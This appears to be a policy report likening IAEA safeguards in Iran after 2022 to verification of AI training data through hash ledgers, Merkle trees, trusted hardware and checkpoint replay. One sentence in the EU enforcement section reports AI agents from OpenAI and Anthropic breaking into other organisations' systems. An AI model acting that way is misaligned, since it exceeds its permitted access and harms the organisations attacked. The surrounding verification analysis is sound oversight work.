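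In June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and current stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as a result, and will not be able to restore it.

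Inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants because the country's ordinary safeguards agreement still required it to let them in. They could count the centrifuges installed there, more than 20,000 by June 2025, and verify the uranium. But they no longer had any way to know how many centrifuges Iran had built and put somewhere else.

### June 2025: the uranium goes out of sight

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors scheduled a visit for 13 June. But Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks, which ended on 24 June, affected seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material. The agency halted its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June had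 decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, just before the attacks. The agency used those visits, Iran's declarations and the plants' past output to estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that themselves. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

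What happened to it next is unclear. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that the country would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran promised to explain the measures in due time.

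The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report dated 12 November 2025, records that the agency reminded Iran on 30 July that verification was already overdue. In the same report, the agency stated that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the bombed sites.

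### 2026: partial access, then almost none

For a few months the inspectors regained some access. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August 2025, and in September Grossi and the foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for further inspections. Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on its case. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had made at least one visit to every facility that escaped the bombing, except a power station in the early stages of construction that contained no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

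Inspectors could still observe the sites by satellite. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) describes commercial satellite images of vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying, and the agency asked for access to check the stock. Iran answered that nobody could expect safeguards to operate normally in the prevailing circumstances, and that both the tunnels and the new Isfahan plant had been attacked. A few days earlier, it had argued that continued threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi maintained that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of those threats.

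Iran had reason to be concerned for its security, since the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The agency stopped inspecting again and did not return to Bushehr until 1–3 June 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published that month, stated that the agency could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran gave the agency no access to any nuclear facility during the next reporting period, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the Board that the British government published.

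In September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, calls this the first such step in 20 years. It adds that Iran is not thought to have recovered the uranium from the bombed sites, and that nobody knows whether the material survived.

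The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, shows little improvement. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi now urges Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy wrote in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

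None of this proves that Iran diverted anything. Two states bombed the sites, and the agency withdrew its inspectors before Iran suspended cooperation. But the agency can't easily tell at present whether a state in this position is honest, so it told Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place.

### What inspectors could still find out

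The agency does not treat all of these losses alike.

| Subject | Last checked | The agency's position |
|---|---|---|
| Production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows | February 2021 | It cannot restore its knowledge |
| Heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | It cannot restore its knowledge |
| Enriched uranium at the bombed sites | May–June 2025 | It wants to re-establish the current status from Iran's reports and its own verification |
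| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | It does not know the plant's exact location or contents |

The difference between the centrifuges and the uranium is probably whether the inspectors have a total to check against. For the uranium they have a good one, which was only days old when the bombing began. If Iran opened the tunnels and the inspectors found all 440.9 kg of the most highly enriched material, they would know none of it was in a secret plant, even though they had not watched it for well over a year.

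IAEA inspectors have no verified total for the centrifuges Iran has built since February 2021. If Iran showed them 3,000 centrifuges in a warehouse, they could count them all and still not know whether it had built 3,000 or 5,000 since that date. Iran could hand over its production records, but the agency would have no recordings of its own to check them against.

Even for the uranium, the agency has spoken only of re-establishing the *current status*, which is less than knowing what happened in between. The bombing may make that difficult too. Suppose the inspectors found 400 kg of the 60% material and could not find the other 40.9 kg. At full enrichment, the missing part would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. It might be under the rubble, or someone might have driven it away. Normally a seal or a camera recording would help to decide between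 the two, but there may be none for this period. (A gap in the record of an AI training run might be easier to deal with, if a verifier could replay the missing steps from a saved checkpoint.)

North Korea's case is worse. It expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and within a few years it had restarted work on both enriched uranium and plutonium. According to an article republished by Georgia Tech, outsiders now depend on satellite images, earthquake sensors and detection of radioactive gases such as xenon, and inspectors who regain access may not be able to clarify what happened in the meantime. Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force, and the agency has a figure for how much uranium Iran had on the day the bombing began. In North Korea, returning inspectors would find material produced over many years that they had never measured, so they would have the same problem with uranium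 and plutonium that they already have with Iran's centrifuges.

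## The case for a ledger of training data

A text corpus would be much easier to verify after a gap in inspections like Iran's than uranium was. If inspectors recorded the contents of a developer's storage in May and could not return until the following spring, they could then use software to check within about a day whether even a comma had changed, without needing camera footage from the months between. The main attraction of keeping accounts of training data is that checking the stock takes little work and gives an exact result, and anyone with access can repeat it.

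Under such a system, the developer would record every document it receives or later removes. Before training began, it would give an outside party a fingerprint of the final corpus. The training software would record the data it fed to the model, and an inspector would afterwards compare that record with the corpus.

### How the parts correspond

| Nuclear accountancy | Training data | How close the match is |
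|---|---|---|
| Material balance area | A stage with its own storage, such as raw downloads, cleaned text or the final corpus | Close, if the inspector knows every route in and out |
| Key measurement point | The data loader, which feeds text to the chips | Close for the declared run |
| Batch data | A record for each document: hash, source, date of arrival, length | Very close, and more exact |
| Inventory changes | Downloads, purchases, filtering, removal of duplicates | Close, but a removed document may still exist elsewhere |
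| Physical stocktake | Hashing every stored file again | Very close, and much cheaper |
| Seal | Hash commitment | Partial: it exposes changes but not copying |
| Cameras and monitors | A monitored pipeline | Weak if the developer controls the monitor |

Smaller balance areas cost a nuclear plant extra measurements, but software can count files at every stage for very little money.

The data loader is the natural place to measure, much as the accountancy tanks were at Thorp, because all the text in a declared run passes through it. By then, software has usually cut documents into tokens and packed them end to end into sequences of equal length, so the ledger also has to record which stretch of tokens came from which document.

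Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a recorder of this kind, FG-Trac, and tested it on a small image classifier trained on 60,000 pictures. With FG-Trac running, each pass through the training data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, and accuracy hardly changed. They could retrieve every picture's history from the logs alone. The logs for 100 passes took up 1.2 gigabytes, or about 200 bytes per picture per pass. A 10-trillion-token corpus might contain ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, so at the same rate a single pass would need about 2 terabytes, a trivial amount of storage for a company that trains large models.

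FG-Trac added more time on two sets of brain scans, where training took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. Part of the extra time came from estimating how much each scan had influenced the model, a step that a ledger could leave out. All of these models were far smaller than a modern language model, so the figures show only that the record-keeping itself need not add much time.

The comparison between hashes and seals is less exact. A broken seal shows that someone opened a drum, even if they took nothing, whereas a hash can show that someone changed a file but not that they read or copied it. But accidents in handling can't break a hash as they can a seal, and inspectors can check a hash without also examining a container for new welds, which could mean that someone got in without breaking the seal.

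### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. A file's hash is the same on every computer, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given hash, so a developer who has submitted a hash can't later pass off another file as the original.

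A developer with ten billion documents could use a Merkle tree to submit one hash instead of ten billion. Software hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, called the root, remains.

This example uses four documents and replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule that anyone can check by hand. The documents' hashes are 17, 58, 63 and 88. The rule combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. The first pair gives 3 × 17 + 7 × 58 = 457, which leaves 53. Now suppose someone alters the third document, so that its hash changes from 63 to 20.

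| | Original | Third document altered |
|---|---|---|
| Document hashes | 17, 58, 63, 88 | 17, 58, 20, 88 |
| First pair combined | 53 | 53 |
| Second pair combined | 98 | 70 |
| Root | 37 | 43 |

An inspector who had kept only the number 37 would know that something in the corpus had changed. The inspector could also find which document had changed by comparing the two trees from the top down, without looking at the first pair.

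The tree also lets a developer prove that one document is in the corpus without revealing the others. To show that the third document is there, the developer supplies it along with the numbers 88 and 53. The inspector hashes the document to get 63, combines 63 with 88 to get 98, then combines 53 with 98 to get 37. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling call this an inclusion proof in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the corpus. For ten billion documents, it needs at most 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

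A cheat could easily find another document that fits the toy tree, because its hash has only 101 possible results, whereas SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup>. The specification also puts one marker in front of a document and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a document.

### Signed logs that can only grow

A ledger keeps growing, so the inspector also needs to know that nobody has rewritten its earlier entries. Suppose three more documents arrive, with hashes 5, 71 and 30. Under the same rule, 5 and 71 combine to make 7, and 7 and 30 combine to make 29. The old root, 37, and the new branch, 29, then combine to make a new root, 11.

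An inspector who kept the number 37 needs only the number 29 to check the old entries. Combining them gives 11, which matches the new root, so the first four documents are still there in their original order. With a real hash function, a developer who had swapped the third document couldn't find a number that combines with 37 to give the new root. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

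The log's operator signs and dates each root. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it, so the operator cannot later deny having issued that root. An operator could still keep two logs and show one to the inspector and the other to everybody else. The specification warns of this and concludes that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, recommends regularly publishing the roots in systems that the operator does not control. Two inspectors who compared the roots they received would also notice the difference.

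### Presence and absence

A log of this kind can prove that a developer recorded a particular document, or that the document is missing from the log. If the hashes are in numerical order, as they happen to be in the four-document example, a barred paper with hash 60 would have to appear between 58 and 63. Those two hashes are adjacent, so the paper isn't in the log. An inspector could also keep the whole list and search it. Ten billion SHA-256 hashes take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

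However, the log must be complete for a paper's absence to show that the developer didn't train on it. If the developer trained on the paper but never entered it, every inclusion and consistency proof will still succeed. Kamimura distinguishes a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from its completeness, meaning that nobody has left any out. He proposes consistency proofs and numbered entries as a remedy for omissions, but these would catch a developer who deletes an entry afterwards, not one who never made it.

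Searching by hash also finds only exact copies. Adding one space to a barred paper gives it a new hash, so inspectors would have to search the text as well. A paraphrase or translation would be even harder to find.

### A balance that should be exactly zero

A hash identifies a file exactly, so a ledger of data works like the accounts of a fuel store. The material balance equation applies, with documents in place of kilograms, and there is no measurement error. At the 1% error expected at a reprocessing plant, the uncertainty for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 100 billion tokens, or 5,000 times the combined length of the 2,000 virology papers.

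Any difference between the books and the stock must therefore come from a mistake or a violation, and inspectors can trace it to individual files by comparing two lists of hashes. Under a ban on certain texts, a negative MUF is the worrying result, because it means the store contains more documents than the books record.

In one respect, a document is even easier to account for than a fuel assembly. Someone could stamp an assembly's serial number on a dummy, but a document's hash is computed from its text, so substituting a different text would change the hash.

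Real pipelines would still produce innocent discrepancies. A crashed program can leave half-written files, and a run that restarts after a fault may read some batches twice. Staff at Thorp wrongly blamed a calculation for a real loss. A developer's engineers could just as easily blame a software bug for three extra files, but here the inspector could open and read them.

### The virology papers in the ledger

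Suppose a developer buys an archive of one million scientific papers that includes 1,400 of the 2,000 papers on the treaty's list. An independent body runs the log and returns a signed, dated receipt for each statement the developer registers.

| Day | Event | Who signs what | Papers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The archive arrives | The supplier signs the root of what it sent, and the developer signs the root of what it received | 1,000,000 |
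| 3 | Software converts the files to plain text and rejects 2,100 damaged ones | The developer signs a list pairing each old hash with a new one, and names the program | 997,900 |
| 4 | A filter removes the 1,400 listed papers | The developer signs the removals and the reason | 996,500 |
| 6 | Software removes 46,500 duplicates | The developer signs the removals | 950,000 |
| 7 | Stocktake: software hashes every stored file | The developer signs the result, and the inspector repeats the count and countersigns | 950,000 |
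| 8 | The developer commits to the corpus and to the order in which the run will use it | The developer signs the root, and the log operator signs the receipt | 950,000 |
| 10–100 | Training | The data loader signs a record of each batch with a key built into the hardware, and the log operator signs a root every day | 950,000 |
| 101 | Reconciliation | The developer signs the hash of the final weights, and the inspector signs the conclusion | 950,000 |

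The store started empty, a million files came in, and 50,000 went out. The stocktake found the other 950,000, so the records balance exactly. If it had found 950,003, the inspector would have asked that day for the three extra files.

On day 3 every hash changes at once, much as fuel changes form when a plant dissolves it. The inspector can check this step by rerunning the conversion program on a few thousand of the original files, which should produce identical output. A plant operator can't check a result this way, because the same fuel can't be dissolved twice. The inspector can also use software to search all 950,000 texts, not just a random sample, for the titles and distinctive passages of the listed papers.

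The day 8 receipt is dated before the training run, so a developer who planned to cheat would have to lie before knowing what weights the run would produce, and couldn't search afterwards for a false dataset to fit them. The developer would also get the receipt almost immediately, whereas the IAEA may wait up to two months to hear of a plutonium transfer. Comparing the ledger with the weights, as Choi and colleagues propose, would be a separate check.

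Developers may object to showing inspectors their whole corpus, which is often a trade secret. A hash hides the text, but anyone who has a copy of a published paper can hash it and look for a match. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a ledger for valuing training documents, prevents this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it. That would protect the developer from rivals but also stop the inspector from looking up the 2,000 listed papers without the developer's help.

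The supplier's signature gives the inspector a second record to compare with the developer's, just as the shipper's and receiver's records can be compared when nuclear material is transferred. If the developer claimed to have received only 998,600 papers, the two roots would differ. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose something similar on a national scale: a public trust would collect text from the web, license it to commercial developers, and check that those who had agreed to use only its data did so. But they consider an outright ban on scraping the web infeasible, and they admit that small teams would be difficult to police. Most nuclear material comes from a limited number of mines and plants, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download scientific papers.

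Suppose the developer keeps the 1,400 papers it removed on day 4 and feeds them to the model on day 50 through a second data loader that keeps no records. The ledger still balances and every signature is valid. The nuclear equivalent is running undeclared plutonium through a plant between two stocktakes.

### Making the chips refuse unlogged text

Website certificates present a similar problem. Browsers use them to tell a genuine site from a fake, but the issuing companies sometimes give one to the wrong party. A public log makes such mistakes visible, but it can't force anyone to enter a certificate. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to reject any certificate that isn't in a log. An unlogged certificate would then be useless, so issuers would have to log them all.

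The equivalent for AI would be training software that rejects unlogged text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a partial version, a training program that checks the dataset's root before loading any data and stops if the root doesn't match. That should work well against an outsider who tampers with the files, but a dishonest developer could delete the check. Browsers can enforce the logging rule for certificates because the companies that issue them don't control everyone's browser.

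The inspector therefore needs a pipeline that the developer can't secretly modify. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs the pipeline inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it is running and is designed to keep even the machine's operator from altering it. It hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage, signs the result, and includes each stage's record in the next stage's record. In trials that fine-tuned two existing language models, it added less than 8% overhead to training.

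Spoczynski and colleagues argue that this record would reveal inputs the developer had failed to declare, but in their trials they measured speed and did not include anyone trying to cheat. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which a developer that owns its data centre is well placed to attempt. They found that support for this kind of proof was still patchy on graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training. Chen and colleagues say that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass the logging, and that dealing with them will require trusted hardware or something like it.

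The ledger's completeness depends on controlling the chips, because even a perfect monitor covers only the machines it is installed on, and the developer may have secret copies of the data elsewhere. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal, which is why Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider computing hardware easier to control verifiably than data.

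### Standards for signed records

Most of the cryptographic parts of the ledger already exist as published standards. The most general is *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in June 2026. Under it, a company signs a statement about a product and submits it to a log. The log's operator checks the signature and whether the statement meets the log's admission rules, then adds the statement and returns a receipt. If the statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the company can submit a hash of it instead. Microsoft documents a service that issues such receipts.

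The standard's examples concern software, but its format would suit a list of training documents equally well. However, the operator does not have to look at what a statement contains, so a developer could register a false list and get a valid receipt. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but holds them accountable. If someone later discovers that the list is false, the developer can't deny having registered it.

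Other standards cover related problems. Spoczynski and colleagues describe C2PA, which photographers and news organisations adopted to record where an image came from and how it has changed. Some now apply it to datasets. Other standards are used to record how a developer built a piece of software, or to sign a finished model. Kamimura's draft framework for AI records, which expired in July 2026, covers only the decisions that AI systems make in use, not their training data.

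*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concerns mathematical proofs that a developer carried out a training procedure correctly. It calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Conversely, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its ledger protects the records but does not prove that the training was done correctly.

### What the law requires in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This duty took effect in August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* dates the mandatory template to August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".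 According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that collect data online must list the websites that supplied the most data.

A list like this would reveal little about the virology papers. They make up so little of the corpus that their source might not be among the biggest websites. If they came from a large repository of scientific papers, the list would show the repository's name but not which papers the developer had taken. A state that reported to the IAEA in this way would name its main uranium suppliers but provide no inventory.

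The summaries serve a different purpose, which is to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A publisher that sees its website listed at least knows which AI provider to ask. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, offers a framework for judging the quality of these summaries, but even a clear and detailed summary can omit some of the training data.

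California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also relies on disclosure. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not require hashes or provide for an inspector.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules, and its powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about data that was never recorded. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU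 can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen did not mention training data.

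None of these laws or standards currently provides independent verification of what a developer trained on. The AI Office comes closest, because it can demand documents that a developer would rather not publish. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), compared with 848 for the IAEA's safeguards. It also has no commitments made before training to check those documents against. If it asked a developer today for a complete list of the documents an existing model was trained on, it could not tell whether the developer had kept that list since the training run or compiled it last week.

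## Checking a declared dataset against the model it produced

In the ledger example, the developer fed 1,400 barred papers to the model on day 50 through a second data loader, and the ledger still balanced. But the papers changed the weights, so an inspector could take the last checkpoint before day 50, train it on the logged batches alone and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The inspector would find a difference that the logged batches did not account for. Scales and laboratory samples provide the same kind of check on a plutonium ledger, because they don't depend on what the operator wrote down.

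### What the verifier has to be able to do

The idea grew out of Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The claimant gives a verifier the training data and checkpoints, and the verifier reruns a few segments of training to see whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next. That scheme only has to stop a thief who uses less compute than the original training run did. Choi and colleagues had to assume an adversary with more resources, since a developer that can fund a large training run can also fund efforts to hide what went into it.

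Choi and colleagues define a valid Proof-of-Training-Data as one where the verifier accepts the true dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any other dataset that the developer could feasibly prepare and declare. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. They offer a set of tests but don't claim that these meet the definition. They concede that a check using much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs in only a few documents.

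Most of the tests concern a condition called faithfulness, which requires that a verifier be able to detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. The other condition, uniqueness, requires that the developer be unable to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights.

### A starting point that depends on the data

To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues make the developer derive its random seed from the dataset:

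s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public algorithms then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents, and the verifier can recompute both.

Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the documents. A developer that swapped a document after training would have to explain why its checkpoints didn't match the new starting weights and order. It also couldn't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it wouldn't know what the weights would be when training reached those documents.

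This fails for the toy model with a single weight, which ends at w = 3 from any starting point. Honest training on either of its two batches therefore gives the same result. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this exception for simple linear models, but they have only an informal argument for large networks. Rearranging the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the model's outputs, and the number of ways to arrange 1,000 units has more than 2,500 digits. Training from a random start could end near any of these arrangements, so a developer is very unlikely to reach the same weights twice.

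The developer also needs to have the dataset before training begins. If data arrive in instalments, the developer can compute a new seed for each one. But the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training examples during training.

### Replaying a segment

The developer saves a checkpoint after each segment of training. To check segment i, the verifier loads the previous checkpoint, W(i−1), trains on the declared batches in the declared order, and obtains its own version of the next one, Ŵ(i). It then computes the reproduction error:

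error = ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ ÷ ½ ( ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ + ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖ )

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The error is the distance between the two versions divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment.

Suppose a model has two weights, which start the segment at (0, 0), and the developer reports (3, 4) at the end. If the replay ends at (3, 3.9), the gap between the two endpoints is 0.1. Their average distance from the start is 4.96, so the error is 0.1/4.96, or about 2%. If the replay ends at (4, 3), the error is 28%, and the declared data probably don't explain the checkpoint.

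Rerunning a training segment rarely reproduces the weights exactly, even when the developer has reported it honestly, so the verifier has to set a tolerance. Tightening it makes undeclared data harder to hide but also causes more honest developers to fail the check. Nuclear inspectors make the same tradeoff when they decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. A ledger of documents has no measurement error, but checking it against the weights introduces some.

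Replay also takes a lot of computing. A government that repeated every training run in full would need as much computing as all AI developers combined, so Choi and colleagues replay only a few segments.

### What a model remembers of its latest data

They choose those segments partly with a cheaper test, based on an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. A model predicts the texts it has just trained on slightly better than comparable texts it has never seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

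M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

For example, a checkpoint might have an average loss of 3.05 on held-out texts and 3.08 on a particular document, which gives M = −0.03. If the figures at the next checkpoint are 3.00 and 2.90, M has risen to 0.10. The rise of 0.13 suggests that the developer trained on that document between the two checkpoints. A single document is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the change in M over a sample of documents.

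Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorization of each data segment was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. When they compared the checkpoints with a different data order, the pattern disappeared. They also found the pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a sample of 0.1% of the data was enough to reveal it. In the 70-million-parameter model, the pattern was much weaker near the end of training, when the updates were small.

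The verifier samples 1% of the data and computes losses on four sets of that size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training update, so the loss calculations require 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the computing used for training. Replaying segments requires additional computing.

### Data left out and data added

A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped, which would matter if a rule required certain safety training. The verifier measures how much the memorization of held-out texts rose during the segment and sets a threshold that 10% of them fall below. Documents the developer used should seldom fall below this threshold. Suppose 1% of them do. Skipped documents behave like held-out texts, so 10% of them fall below it. If the developer skipped half the segment, 5.5% of the declared documents fall below the threshold. Dividing that by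 10% gives 0.55, an upper limit on the fraction skipped.

Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, with 20 random seeds. The test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. It worked less well on the smallest Pythia model, where the limit was too loose to be much use.

Secret additions were harder to find. When Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment, the memorization test showed no difference, because a verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and replay confirmed that the declared data did not account for the movement. Replay also caught an addition of 1/32 in the smallest Pythia model. If a developer spread its additions over much of the run, replaying a few random segments should catch them, but Choi and colleagues admit that a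 modest amount in a few segments would go undetected.

The computer code came to about 25 million tokens, slightly more than the 2,000 virology papers. But a segment in that experiment held only about 490 million tokens. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during a 10-trillion-token run, each segment would hold 10 billion tokens, and the papers would make up 0.2% of a segment.

An inspector enforcing the virology rule has one advantage in having the list of papers. They could measure the model's memorization of all 2,000 at every checkpoint and look for a sudden rise, provided that the checkpoints are genuine.

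False checkpoints also leave traces. When a transcript combined two runs, the weights jumped abnormally far at the join, and the model's memorization of earlier data ended abruptly. Checkpoints that did not come from training lacked the usual peak in memorization after each segment.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors split each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different processor models split it differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. A small difference between the auditor's result and the developer's therefore does not necessarily mean that the developer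 made a false declaration.

One remedy is to make every machine round in the same way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. They fixed the order of every sum and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position. Anyone can download a checkpoint, replay a step on an Nvidia graphics processor, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and expect the same result down to the last bit. The check therefore has no margin of error that could conceal an undeclared document. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the researchers hope that many volunteers will each check some of the steps.

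Their training software ran about five times slower than optimised standard software. They used low-precision numbers to save time, and the model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison model trained at ordinary precision.

Exact replay adds much less overhead if the verifier has the same kind of chip as the developer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Larger models are harder, because one common way of splitting each layer across several chips communicates 64% to 89% slower under the settings exact replay needs. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but it used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights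 unchanged, which is a much lighter task than pretraining.

The alternative is to accept small differences and measure how large they normally are. Su, Yao and colleagues (*OVIG*, 2026) ran honest training on ten graphics processors and used the results to set a limit on the difference between the developer's gradients and the verifier's. With the training configuration unchanged, the limit wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. When they reused the limit for other datasets and processors, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1%. They detected every form of cheating they tried, including one designed to stay within the limit. Three earlier methods, including the one by Choi and colleagues, each failed in at least one setting.

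The checks increased computation by 14.3%, and the developer had to keep evidence only once every 2,000 steps. But the method covers only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients. Keeping evidence less often saves storage but may require a looser limit, which could give a developer some room to cheat.

### Choosing what to replay

A sample protects against cheating only if the developer can't predict it. In most of these schemes, the developer seals its records with hash commitments before anyone draws the random steps.

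*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead checks the run as it happens. Its software replays a random 1% of updates on the developer's own machines and records a compressed fingerprint of the weights after every update. Any change to the weights must either alter the fingerprint or affect a great many weights at once. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The software reliably caught added data that the memorization test missed, although Liu and Sharma spread the additions evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch.

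Their practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's computer, and they assume the developer can't forge the program's behavior. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, which is what they built it for, but a government would probably not accept it from a rival.

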